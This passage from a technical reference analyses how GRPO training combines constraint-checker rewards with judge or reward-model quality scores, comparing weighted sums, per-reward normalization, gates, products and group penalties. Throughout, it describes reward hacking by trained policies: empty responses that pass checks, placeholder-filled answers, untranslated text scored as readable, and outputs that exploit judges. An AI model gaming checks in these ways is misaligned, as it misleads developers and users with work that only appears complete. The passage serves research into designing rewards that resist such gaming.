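$$A_i = \frac{w\,(V_i - \bar{V}) + (1-w)\,(S_i - \bar{S})}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where the bars mark the group's averages. A score's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by its spread within the group. If half the responses pass the check, $V$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a judge gives nearly all of them a 7 or an 8 out of ten, the standard deviation of $S$ is about 0.05. At equal stated weights, the checker then has ten times the influence of the judge.

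The balance also shifts during training. When a share $p$ of a group passes, the standard deviation of $V$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half pass, 0.24 when 15 of 16 pass, and 0 when all do. The same formula can therefore reward mostly compliance on hard constraints and mostly quality on easy ones.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version for very large groups. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $r_k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total, then

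$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \operatorname{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_k}$$

For unrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy barely learns from the first. In the leaves example at $w = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.79 for the checker and 0.42 for the quality score.

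The same paper gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more between responses. After GRPO training, readability had risen from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy had fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. One response simplified the source sentence in English instead of translating it. It scored 0.99 for readability because the formula penalizes difficult Japanese words, and the response contained no Japanese. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

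Neither score was a constraint checker, but the failure is the same as with "No. 0 1 2 3 4" in the earlier IFBench example. The English sentence did get a lower accuracy score, 0.57. The sum therefore included a quality signal, but its differences were too small to prevent the failure.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues proposed normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. With that change, the same Llama model kept its accuracy at 0.66 and its readability at 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time.

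A few months later, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same step from a different problem in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). A group of two responses, with two rewards that are each 0 or 1, illustrates the problem. Suppose the first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, and their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. A response that complies and answers well therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that only complies.

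GDPO applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately and adds the results, optionally with weights. The sums are −1 and +1 in the first case, where the two responses differ on one reward, and −2 and +2 in the second, where they differ on both. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation.) A final step subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. This step uses the same divisor for all prompts, unlike GRPO's division, so it preserves the difference between the two cases.

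Separate normalization also removes the problem of the unscaled reward model, since the scale of a single reward doesn't affect its advantages.

For the leaves prompt, the calculation adds the two columns of single-score advantages from the first table in this reference. With equal weights and before the batch step, the sums are +1.67 for A, −0.12 for B, +0.27 for C and −1.82 for D. GRPO would give the same ranking at $w = 0.40$. Within one group, normalizing the rewards separately always amounts to a weighted sum with each weight divided by that reward's spread. This makes the weights mean what a developer probably intended, but it still trades compliance off against quality. Here too, no choice of weights gives both B and C a negative advantage.

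The method helps more when a group contains nothing like A. Suppose a group has two responses like B and two like C. At $w = 0.45$, each B earns 0.505 and each C earns 0.495. Each reward is 0.005 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so GRPO gives the Bs an advantage of +1 and the Cs −1. At $w = 0.44$ the signs are reversed. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO for a different task, explains that when two rewards move in opposite directions, the spread of their sum can shrink toward zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages. With separate normalization, the two advantages of every response cancel exactly, and the group has no effect.

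Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would get a training signal from a group in which two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so that every total is 1. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages on its own. But the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every response, as in GRPO.

### The tool-calling experiments

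The main test of GDPO with a format check uses tool calling, in which a model answers a request by calling outside programs. One reward is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranges from −3 to 3 and measures how well the calls match the correct ones. Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and averaged the results over five runs. On the smaller model, they also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

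| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO came out ahead on both measures, by more on the smaller model. Without the division, the model ended up producing no correctly formatted output, even though its accuracy was nearly as good as with ordinary GRPO. This is more surprising, because removing the division seems like a simpler fix for the two-response problem. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.

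Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The different scales of the two rewards offer a more specific explanation, since the accuracy reward can differ by 6 points between responses and the format reward by only 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update from a group that differs only in format as large as the update from a group that differs widely in accuracy. Without the division, the format groups have much smaller advantages, and the accuracy groups may outweigh them.

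Weng and colleagues made the same change and got the opposite result. They subtract the group's mean from each reward and multiply by 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this version improved faster than the one that divides and reached a higher IFEval reward. They argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives identical advantages to a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which contains real differences, and a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which is close to a tie. All of their scores lie between 0 and 1, so none could dominate through scale alone, as the accuracy reward could in the tool-calling run. Whether to divide seems to depend on whether developers have already put the rewards on a common scale, though nobody has tested the two setups side by side.

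GDPO doesn't guarantee that the model will follow developers' intended priorities either. In separate experiments on mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on an easy length limit hardly changed how often the model exceeded it. They got better control by giving the length reward only when the answer was correct.

### Replies to GDPO

The later paper *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether every reward should have equal weight, since models learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly all responses earn almost the same score on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalizing each reward separately enlarges them to the size of a real signal. In one of the paper's examples, differences of 0.05 on a reward the model has already learned become advantages of ±1.41, enough to reverse the order of the two best responses.

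When a checker is combined with a judge, this objection applies mainly to the judge. If 15 of 16 responses pass a word limit, GDPO gives the one that fails an advantage of −3.87 on that reward, but that response did break the limit. If a judge gives half the responses 0.70 and the other half 0.72, GDPO turns those scores into advantages of −1 and +1, even though a second run of the judge might reverse the scores.

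He et al. weight each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, measured over the whole batch. They tested this in a tool-calling setup based on the one in *GDPO*. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GDPO reached 35.6% accuracy and GRPO reached 36.3%. Adding the weights to GDPO raised its accuracy to 36.6%. On the 1.5B model, GDPO reached 33.8% and GRPO 32.6%, and adding the weights to GDPO gained only 0.2 points.

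But a large spread doesn't make a reward important. If the four responses in the leaves example were the whole batch, the coefficient of variation would be 1.0 for the checker and 0.70 for the quality score. Using these as weights in GDPO changes B's advantage from −0.12 to +0.25 and C's from +0.27 to −0.12. B, the empty response, benefits because compliance happens to vary more than quality.

*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses conflict between rewards by calculating separate advantages, as GDPO does, and dropping any response whose advantages have opposite signs. In the leaves group, B is above average on the checker and below it on quality, and C is the reverse, so the method drops both. A is above average on both scores and D is below average on both, so training reinforces A and penalizes D. This is close to what a developer would want, except that the method doesn't penalize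 B. A policy that writes mostly empty responses would therefore learn only from its occasional good ones. The method also multiplies the whole group's update by the share of responses it keeps, here one half. A milder version drops a response only if its advantages cancel too completely.

The reported gains are modest. With rewards for tool-calling correctness and length, the strict version reached 62.9% correct on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against 61.6% for GDPO and 61.2% for GRPO, and results varied by one to two points between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strict version reached 58.8%, but GDPO did worse than GRPO, at 55.4% against 57.1%. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was clearer with a third reward for format, where it reached 55.3% correct against 47.8% on the 1.5B model and 60.7% against 56.9% on the Llama model. For two rewards, as with one checker and one quality score, the evidence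 that separate normalization beats a plain sum is mixed.

A test on helpfulness and safety is closer to the tension between constraints and quality, because the helpfulness and safety rewards conflicted throughout training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 5.43 on average with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict filter. The same reward models supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the higher scores could come from better answers or from answers that exploit the reward models.

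Most of these comparisons use rewards with a known correct result, but judges' scores raise the same problem. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to describe images, rewarding them with three continuous scores for accuracy, coverage and fluent language. They prove that, when the competing responses are fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on the total of its scores, so responses with very different strengths can receive the same advantage. They report better descriptions with GDPO's normalization. Among other changes, they go beyond reweighting by giving a description its language score only if its length falls within set limits.

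## Gates, thresholds and products

In a weighted sum, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. A *gate* instead gives one reward only if the response meets another condition. Under BalCapRL's length condition, for example, an image description outside the limits gets no language score, however fluent it is.

### When a smaller weight isn't enough

The mathematics experiments in *GDPO* provide a good reason to use a gate. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on competition problems with two rewards. A correct final answer earned 1 point, and so did staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes). Staying within the limit is much easier than answering correctly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same two rewards earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

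Giving the length reward only for correct answers prioritized correctness much more effectively than lowering the weight on length. The team kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers |
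|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, training raised accuracy when the length reward was gated but lowered it when the reward was ungated. The gated model gave more overlong answers than the ungated one, though still far fewer than before training. The gate changed GDPO's accuracy less on four other mathematics benchmarks, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9. The gate also gave the reward weights their expected effect, so that lowering the weight of the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

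The hard problems probably explain much of this. When every response to a problem is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO reinforces the short wrong answers at full strength because normalizing cancels the length reward's weight. GDPO applies its weights after normalizing, so halving that weight halves the reinforcement, but that may still be enough for a limit this easy to meet. With the gate, short wrong answers get no reward, so they are no longer reinforced.

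### Which reward goes behind the gate

In the mathematics experiment, the length limit is the constraint and correctness is the quality of the answer, so the gate rewards compliance only when the answer is correct. A developer can also do the reverse and reward quality only when the response meets the constraint, which protects against a different failure.

The table applies both rules to the autumn leaves prompt. Under the compliance-first rule, a response that passes the check earns 1 point plus its quality score $S$. Under the quality-first rule, every response earns $S$, plus 1 point if $S$ is at least 0.5 and the response passes the check.

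| Response | Compliance first: reward | Advantage | Quality first: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies, answers well | 1.7 | +1.37 | 1.7 | +1.52 |
| B: complies, says nothing | 1.1 | +0.55 | 0.1 | −0.97 |
| C: five sentences, answers well | 0 | −0.96 | 0.9 | +0.27 |
| D: does neither | 0 | −0.96 | 0.2 | −0.82 |

The compliance-first rule still reinforces the empty response B, which gets a point for passing whether or not it explains anything. However, the rule prevents a longer explanation from increasing C's reward. The quality-first rule gives B the lowest advantage of the four but slightly reinforces C, because C's quality alone puts it above the group's average.

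The policy can pursue the ungated reward alone, because a response can earn it without passing the gate. A developer who mainly fears literal compliance should therefore gate the checker's reward, so that it counts only when the response meets a quality threshold. If a program has to read the output and breaks on the wrong format, it makes more sense to gate the quality reward, so that it counts only when the response passes the checker.

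### A cutoff on the reward model's score

Pyatkin and colleagues use a compliance-first gate and add a penalty for poor answers. With $V$ for the checkers' reward and $S$ for the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the four responses about leaves scores of 7.1, 1, 9 and 2. A earns 2 points, B earns 0.5, and C and D earn nothing, since the reward model's score doesn't count for responses that fail the check. The advantages are +1.68 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.76 for the other two. GRPO reinforces only the response that complies and answers well, which no weighted sum could achieve for this group. Without the penalty, B would earn 1 point and have an advantage of +0.30, so GRPO would reinforce it too.

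But this outcome depends on A scoring above the cutoff. If A scores 7.0 instead of 7.1, it earns 0.5 like B, and the advantages become +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, the same as in checker-only training. The same thing happens on every single-constraint prompt where some responses pass the check but none of those scores above 7. This could happen often, because the scores have no common zero across prompts, and the best possible answer to an awkward request may get a 6.

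The rule also depends on how $V$ counts multiple constraints. The paper gives no values for the multipliers and weights in $V$, and different values create very different incentives. For a prompt with three constraints, the final rewards would be as follows.

| How V counts constraints | One met, good answer | Two met, good answer | All met, poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of constraints met | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
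| One point per constraint | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If $V$ is the share of constraints met, a well-written response that meets one of three earns far more than a poor one that meets all of them, because clearing the cutoff rather than missing it is worth 1.5 points, more than the whole range of $V$. A poor response that meets one constraint would earn −0.17, less than a response that meets none. If $V$ instead gives one point per constraint, good writing makes up for one missed constraint but not for two. Only the all-or-nothing count keeps every incomplete response below every complete one.

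The number of points awarded for a pass also matters. Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the guide to the software the team trained with, includes an example with a reward of 10. If passing the leaves check earned 10 points, A would score 11 and B 9.5. A's advantage would then be +1.14 and B's +0.85, so training would reinforce empty answers almost as strongly as good ones. The guide doesn't specify how many points a pass earned in the mixed run.

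Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B DPO with this rule and got 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The mixed reward produced a little under half of checker-only training's gain over the starting model on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 under checker-only training.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the reward model, because the runs differ in other ways. The mixed run lasted 1,100 steps, with an effective batch size of 512 and 8 responses per prompt. The team's general setup for checker-only training used around 2,000 steps, 16 responses per prompt and a local mini-batch of 32 on each of its 8 GPUs. A shorter checker-only run might also have shown smaller gains and less damage. The prompts may matter too, since a checker-only run from the team's comparison with DPO reached just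 30.6 on IFBench, about the same as the mixed run. An AlpacaEval 2 score for a checker-only checkpoint with an IFEval score near 86 would answer much of the question, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives no judge ratings of the mixed model's answers to constrained prompts, where checker-only training had been damaging.

### Requiring every check to pass

*IFDECORATOR* avoids cutoffs on a numerical score by using only yes-or-no judgments. Its reward is 1 if a response passes every script, every soft criterion and a final *intent check*, and 0 otherwise:

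$$R = V_{\text{intent}} \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{s} s(I, R')\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{c} c(I, R')\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $R'$ the response, $s$ a script that checks a hard constraint, and $c$ a criterion, such as style, that a judge applies. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and".

The intent check is meant to catch poor responses that pass the scripts. In the paper's example, the user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, and a script that looks for the brackets passes a response consisting of the word "title" inside them. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in most runs, therefore checks whether the response covers what the user asked for, has coherent reasoning, suits the type of task, and is safe. A response must meet all four criteria to pass. The prompt template labels the judge's copy of the instruction as the version without strict constraints, presumably so that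 the judge can focus on the request while the scripts check the constraints.

To measure reward hacking, the team wrote trap instructions that invite shortcuts. Programs search the responses for four known patterns: copied placeholders, list entries with no content, trivial repetition, and copied section markers. The *hack rate* is the share of trap instructions on which the response matches any of them. Training never uses the result, so it doesn't reward the policy for replacing these patterns with other ways of cheating on the trap instructions.

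The team reports that the intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but doesn't specify which run had the higher figure. The rate peaked at 65.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with scripts alone. Without the intent check, the rate stayed high even when the team penalized moving away from the reference policy. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the rate nearly as much as the 32-billion-parameter one.

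One output from a run without the intent check is an example of these shortcuts. The prompt included a passage about sport in Plymouth and asked which British Basketball League team plays there, with at least two placeholders in square brackets in the answer. The passage names the Plymouth Raiders, but the response filled two sentences with placeholders such as "[author]", "[team]" and "[city]" and never named the team. A correct answer with two placeholders would also have passed the script.

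*IFDECORATOR* argues that mixing in a reward model sacrifices instruction following for general performance, and presents the intent check as a way to avoid this trade-off. Its ablation contradicts part of that claim, because IFEval accuracy reached 90.0% without the intent check. The text doesn't name the model used in the ablation, but the best of the four complete runs, which started from a 32-billion-parameter model, reached only 87.4%. If the 90.0% belongs to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose complete run reached 83.7%, the intent check lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

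Some of those lost points don't matter to a user, because a response made of placeholders can also pass IFEval's checks. The intent check reduces shortcuts but lowers measured compliance. The ablation doesn't separate placeholder responses from useful ones that the policy stopped writing, so the number of useful responses lost is unknown.

The evidence on general performance is more favorable, with some reservations. The complete training raised the 7B model's average on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code from 67.0 to 67.2. But these benchmarks use questions with one right answer, and even checker-only training barely lowered Tülu 3's scores on similar ones. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the score rose from 18.3 to 30.7. The judge for that test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had also supplied the training reward, so the policy may partly have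 learned to produce responses that this judge rates highly. When the 7B model served as its own judge in training, its general average fell to 64.7.

The hack rate also has limits. The programs recognize four patterns the team had already seen, and a one-word answer such as "config" would probably match none of them. A policy can also learn to write answers that a judge wrongly accepts, and the gate then gives those answers the full reward.

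### Multiplying the scores

A product of the two scores, $R = V \times S$, needs no cutoff or weight. If $V$ can only be 0 or 1, a response that fails the check gets 0 and a response that passes gets its quality score. The product is then a gate, but unlike the compliance-first rule above, it gives no reward for passing alone.

The next table compares the advantages under three of the rules. The column for the reward-model cutoff repeats the example in which A scores 7.1, and the column for yes-or-no checks assumes that the judge accepts responses with an $S$ of at least 0.5.

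| Response | Cutoff on the reward model | Every check must pass | V × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies, answers well | +1.68 | +1.73 | +1.71 |
| B: complies, says nothing | −0.15 | −0.58 | −0.34 |
| C: five sentences, answers well | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| D: does neither | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.69 |

All three rules reinforce only A, but they differ in other groups. If every response passes the check and gives a decent answer, the yes-or-no rule gives them all 1 point and provides no learning signal, while the product still favors the better answers. If no response is like A, the yes-or-no rule works better. Take a group with two responses like B, one like C and one like D. The products are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and after GRPO's division the two empty responses have an advantage of +1, as they would with checker-only training. The yes-or-no rule gives all four responses 0, so the policy doesn't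 change.

Multiplying every quality score by 10 doesn't change the advantages under a product, so the scale of $S$ no longer matters, but its zero point does. If a developer added 10 to each quality score, A and B would earn 10.7 and 10.1, C and D would still earn 0, and the advantages of A and B would be +1.06 and +0.94. The added constant acts as a large reward for passing the check. A judge's score from 1 to 10 already includes a small reward of this kind, because even the worst passing response gets at least 1.

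Negative scores, which reward models often produce, do more harm. Suppose a reward model scores A at −1 and B at −4. C and D fail the check, so their products are 0, the highest rewards in the group. Their advantages are +0.76 each, against +0.15 for A and −1.68 for B. Training would then reinforce C and D, which break the limit, each five times as strongly as A, a good three-sentence explanation.

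Developers can prevent this by converting $S$ to a range that starts at zero, or by giving failures a fixed reward below the scores they expect from passing responses. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, does the latter. A judge can't reliably score a run that the token limit has cut off, so each unfinished run gets −0.5. A finished run gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. This deduction is meant to stop the policy from dropping its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. However, a finished run with a rubric score of 0 and no reasoning would earn −0.6, slightly less than an unfinished run.

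With several constraints and partial credit, $V$ is a fraction and the product is no longer a gate. A response that meets one of three constraints with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.3, while one that meets all three with a quality of 0.2 earns 0.2. Halving either compliance or quality halves the reward. Unlike a sum, the product is still zero whenever either score is zero.

### Products as a logical "and"

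Probability theory offers a justification for multiplying. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the aim that a response should be good in every respect that the developer measures. They call a response good on one property if a reward model would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the response's score on property $i$ and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference response's score. If the judgments on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product. The training reward is its logarithm:

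$$u(x, y) = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x, y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The paper compares two responses to show how the new reward, a product of probabilities, differs from a sum of raw scores. The first response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw scores are almost exactly equal, because the gain from raising one probability from 0.9 to 0.99 offsets the loss from lowering the other from 0.9 to 0.45. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the new reward favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

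Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of an ordinary sum. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when used to pick the best of up to 191 responses without training. Reward hacking plays little part in that setting, so the gain there probably came from treating the two properties as a logical "and".

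The reference response matters as much as the logarithm. When the team trained for helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid step didn't improve the results, and applying the log-sigmoid step without a reference made them worse. A fixed reference value can't work well because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. The fixed cutoff of 7 in Pyatkin and colleagues' rule has the same problem. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained a small model to predict a given percentile of their scores. A developer could set the cutoff the same way, although this would require extra sampling.

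Constraint checkers satisfy the independence assumption automatically, because a program always returns the same result for the same response, so that result can't depend on anyone's judgment of quality. The logarithm is harder to apply, because a failed check has a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. A developer would have to replace that value with some large negative number.

That choice affects GRPO because taking logarithms keeps the ranking of products but changes the distances between them. If a failed check counts as −10 in the leaves example, the advantages are +1.18 for A, +0.78 for B, −0.83 for C and −1.14 for D. The large penalty for failing makes the difference between A and B small by comparison, and GRPO reinforces the empty answer. Wang and colleagues derived the logarithm for the setting they used, PPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.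 With GRPO, the plain product seems better for a binary checker.

### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI used a product reward for safety-related prompts when training GPT-5, with a safety policy in place of a formatting constraint. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as $r = h \times s$, where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ is a safety score, both between 0 and 1 and produced by reward models. A response that severely violates the policy has an $s$ of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. An empty refusal is safe but gets little reward because its $h$ is low.

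Earlier OpenAI models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. With the product, a model can instead earn a good reward by giving as much help as the policy allows. The helpfulness score counts both direct answers and indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. Otherwise, every safe response to a dangerous request would have a low $h$, and the product would barely differ between them. Formatting constraints can create the same problem, as with the tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. The judge would have to rate that recipe relative to others that follow the rule.

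Minor violations get a safety score between 0 and 1, so the model can trade safety for helpfulness. A response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), more than the 0.4 for a fully safe response with helpfulness 0.4. The paper's stated aim is strict adherence to the policy, but the formula guarantees this only for violations severe enough to score close to 0.

A controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the model with the new training gave safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other model on the rest. A grader rated its safe answers to malicious prompts more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated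 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the other, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The two models also learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning, and one was rewarded for correct refusals rather than for a combination of two scores. The experiment supports the whole approach over refusal training, but it doesn't compare the product with a sum or a gate. Neither does the comparison between GPT-5 and the older o3, which differ in much more than their safety rewards.

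### Groups in which every response fails

Strict rules waste some of the policy's responses. If every response in a group fails the gate, the rewards are tied and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A fixed penalty, such as the −0.5 in *RUBAS*, doesn't help because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Ai2's software skips these groups, along with those in which every response succeeds, to save computing time, but the policy has already generated the responses, and the remaining batch is smaller.

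Groups with no successful response quickly become more common as developers add conditions. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all five in only 7.8% of responses, and 27% of groups of 16 responses contain no success. If a judge also rejects half of the compliant responses, that share rises to 53%.

Real prompts can be at least as hard. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. The models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. When failures cluster, more groups fail as a whole than the average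 pass rate would suggest.

*IFDECORATOR* deals with the problem by choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes eight responses to each candidate prompt, and the prompt stays in the training data if at least one response passes but no more than half do. If a prompt is too easy, a language model adds constraints to it and the test is repeated. Five rounds produced 7,324 suitable prompts, and 10,772 were discarded because no response passed. The 7B model's IFEval accuracy was 83.7% when trained with this selection and 79.1% without it.

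Selecting prompts doesn't eliminate groups in which every response fails. The team used groups of five, and a policy that passes one time in eight will fail all five about half the time. The smaller model also struggled with prompts chosen using a larger one. In an experiment with a different training method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, but only 40% of the prompts got at least one passing response. Reinforcement learning still raised its IFEval accuracy by 11 points, so the groups with a passing response were enough to learn from.

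Developers can also give failing responses some reward. The quality-first gate does this. When every response in a group breaks the three-sentence limit, it still gives the better explanation a higher reward, so the policy learns to explain without learning to comply. Partial credit for each constraint met provides a signal about compliance, but it has the trade-offs of fractional $V$.

Small rewards for failing responses can also lead GRPO to reinforce long, wrong responses. Ai2's guide describes this for a format reward on problems with a checkable answer. If no response in the group solves the problem and one very long response gets the format right, that response has the highest reward. The size of that reward doesn't affect the advantages, so GRPO reinforces the long wrong response as strongly as it would a correct one. Ai2 observed that response lengths on unsolved problems fluctuated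 and made training unstable. By default, its software doesn't simply add the format reward to the reward for a correct answer.

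## Penalties and score bands that rank compliant responses first

A weighted sum can reinforce a response that breaks the constraint if its quality score is high enough. This happened to C, the five-sentence explanation of autumn leaves, at a weight of 0.3. Most gates and products prevent this by giving every violation the same low reward, which ignores differences in quality between violations. Two methods from 2025 keep a quality score for every response but adjust the scores to favor compliance. One subtracts a penalty recalculated for each group, and the other puts passing and failing responses in separate reward ranges.

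### A penalty calculated for each group

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR* (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards), developed the penalty at Tencent for creative writing. In one of their examples, an advertising slogan must start with X and have at most 15 words. A reward model gives a compliant 13-word slogan 8.9 and a non-compliant 16-word slogan 9.0, so training on quality alone would reward the violation more.

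The reward model was trained on 200,000 human comparisons of written responses. The verifier is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to list the constraints in the request and check the response against each one. A response passes only if it meets them all, because the team considers partial compliance in creative writing as useless as none.

Responses that pass keep their quality score, and responses that fail lose a penalty $\delta$. The penalty has to be large enough to put every violation below the group's average, since GRPO then gives it a negative advantage. Let $n$ be the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ their original scores, $k$ the number that break a constraint, and $r_{\max}$ the highest score among those $k$. The group's average after the penalty is $(\sum r_i - k\delta)/n$. If the best violation must end up at least $g$ below that average, then

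$$r_{\max} - \delta \le \frac{\sum r_i - k\delta}{n} - g$$

Multiplying by $n$ and collecting the terms with $\delta$ gives the smallest penalty that works:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\max} + n\, g - \sum r_i}{n - k}$$

The other violations have lower scores, so the same penalty puts them below the average too.

The rule guarantees that violations get a negative advantage, but it doesn't rank every compliant response above every violation. In the paper's example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, and the second one breaks a constraint. With $g = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so only the first response gets a positive advantage. But the second response still ranks above the third, which complies, with an advantage of −0.46 compared with −0.93 for the third.

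For the leaves prompt, with $g = 0.1$, the penalty is $(3.6 + 0.4 - 1.9)/2 = 1.05$.

| Response | S | Reward after the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complies, answers well | 0.7 | 0.70 | +1.35 |
| B: complies, says nothing | 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.27 |
| C: five sentences, answers well | 0.9 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| D: does neither | 0.2 | −0.85 | −1.44 |

The average is now −0.05, so C and D are below it, as intended. But the empty response B is above it, so GRPO reinforces B. The penalty lowers the average as well as the scores of the violating responses, which helps any response that passes the constraint check, however little content it has.

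These advantages are almost the same as those of a weighted sum with $w = 0.5$. Subtracting $\delta$ from the failures has the same effect within a group as adding $\delta$ to the passes, so the method amounts to a weighted sum with $w = \delta/(1+\delta)$, here 0.51. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, it chooses a new weight for each group, so developers don't have to tune one. But no penalty can give both B and C a negative advantage, just as no fixed weight could.

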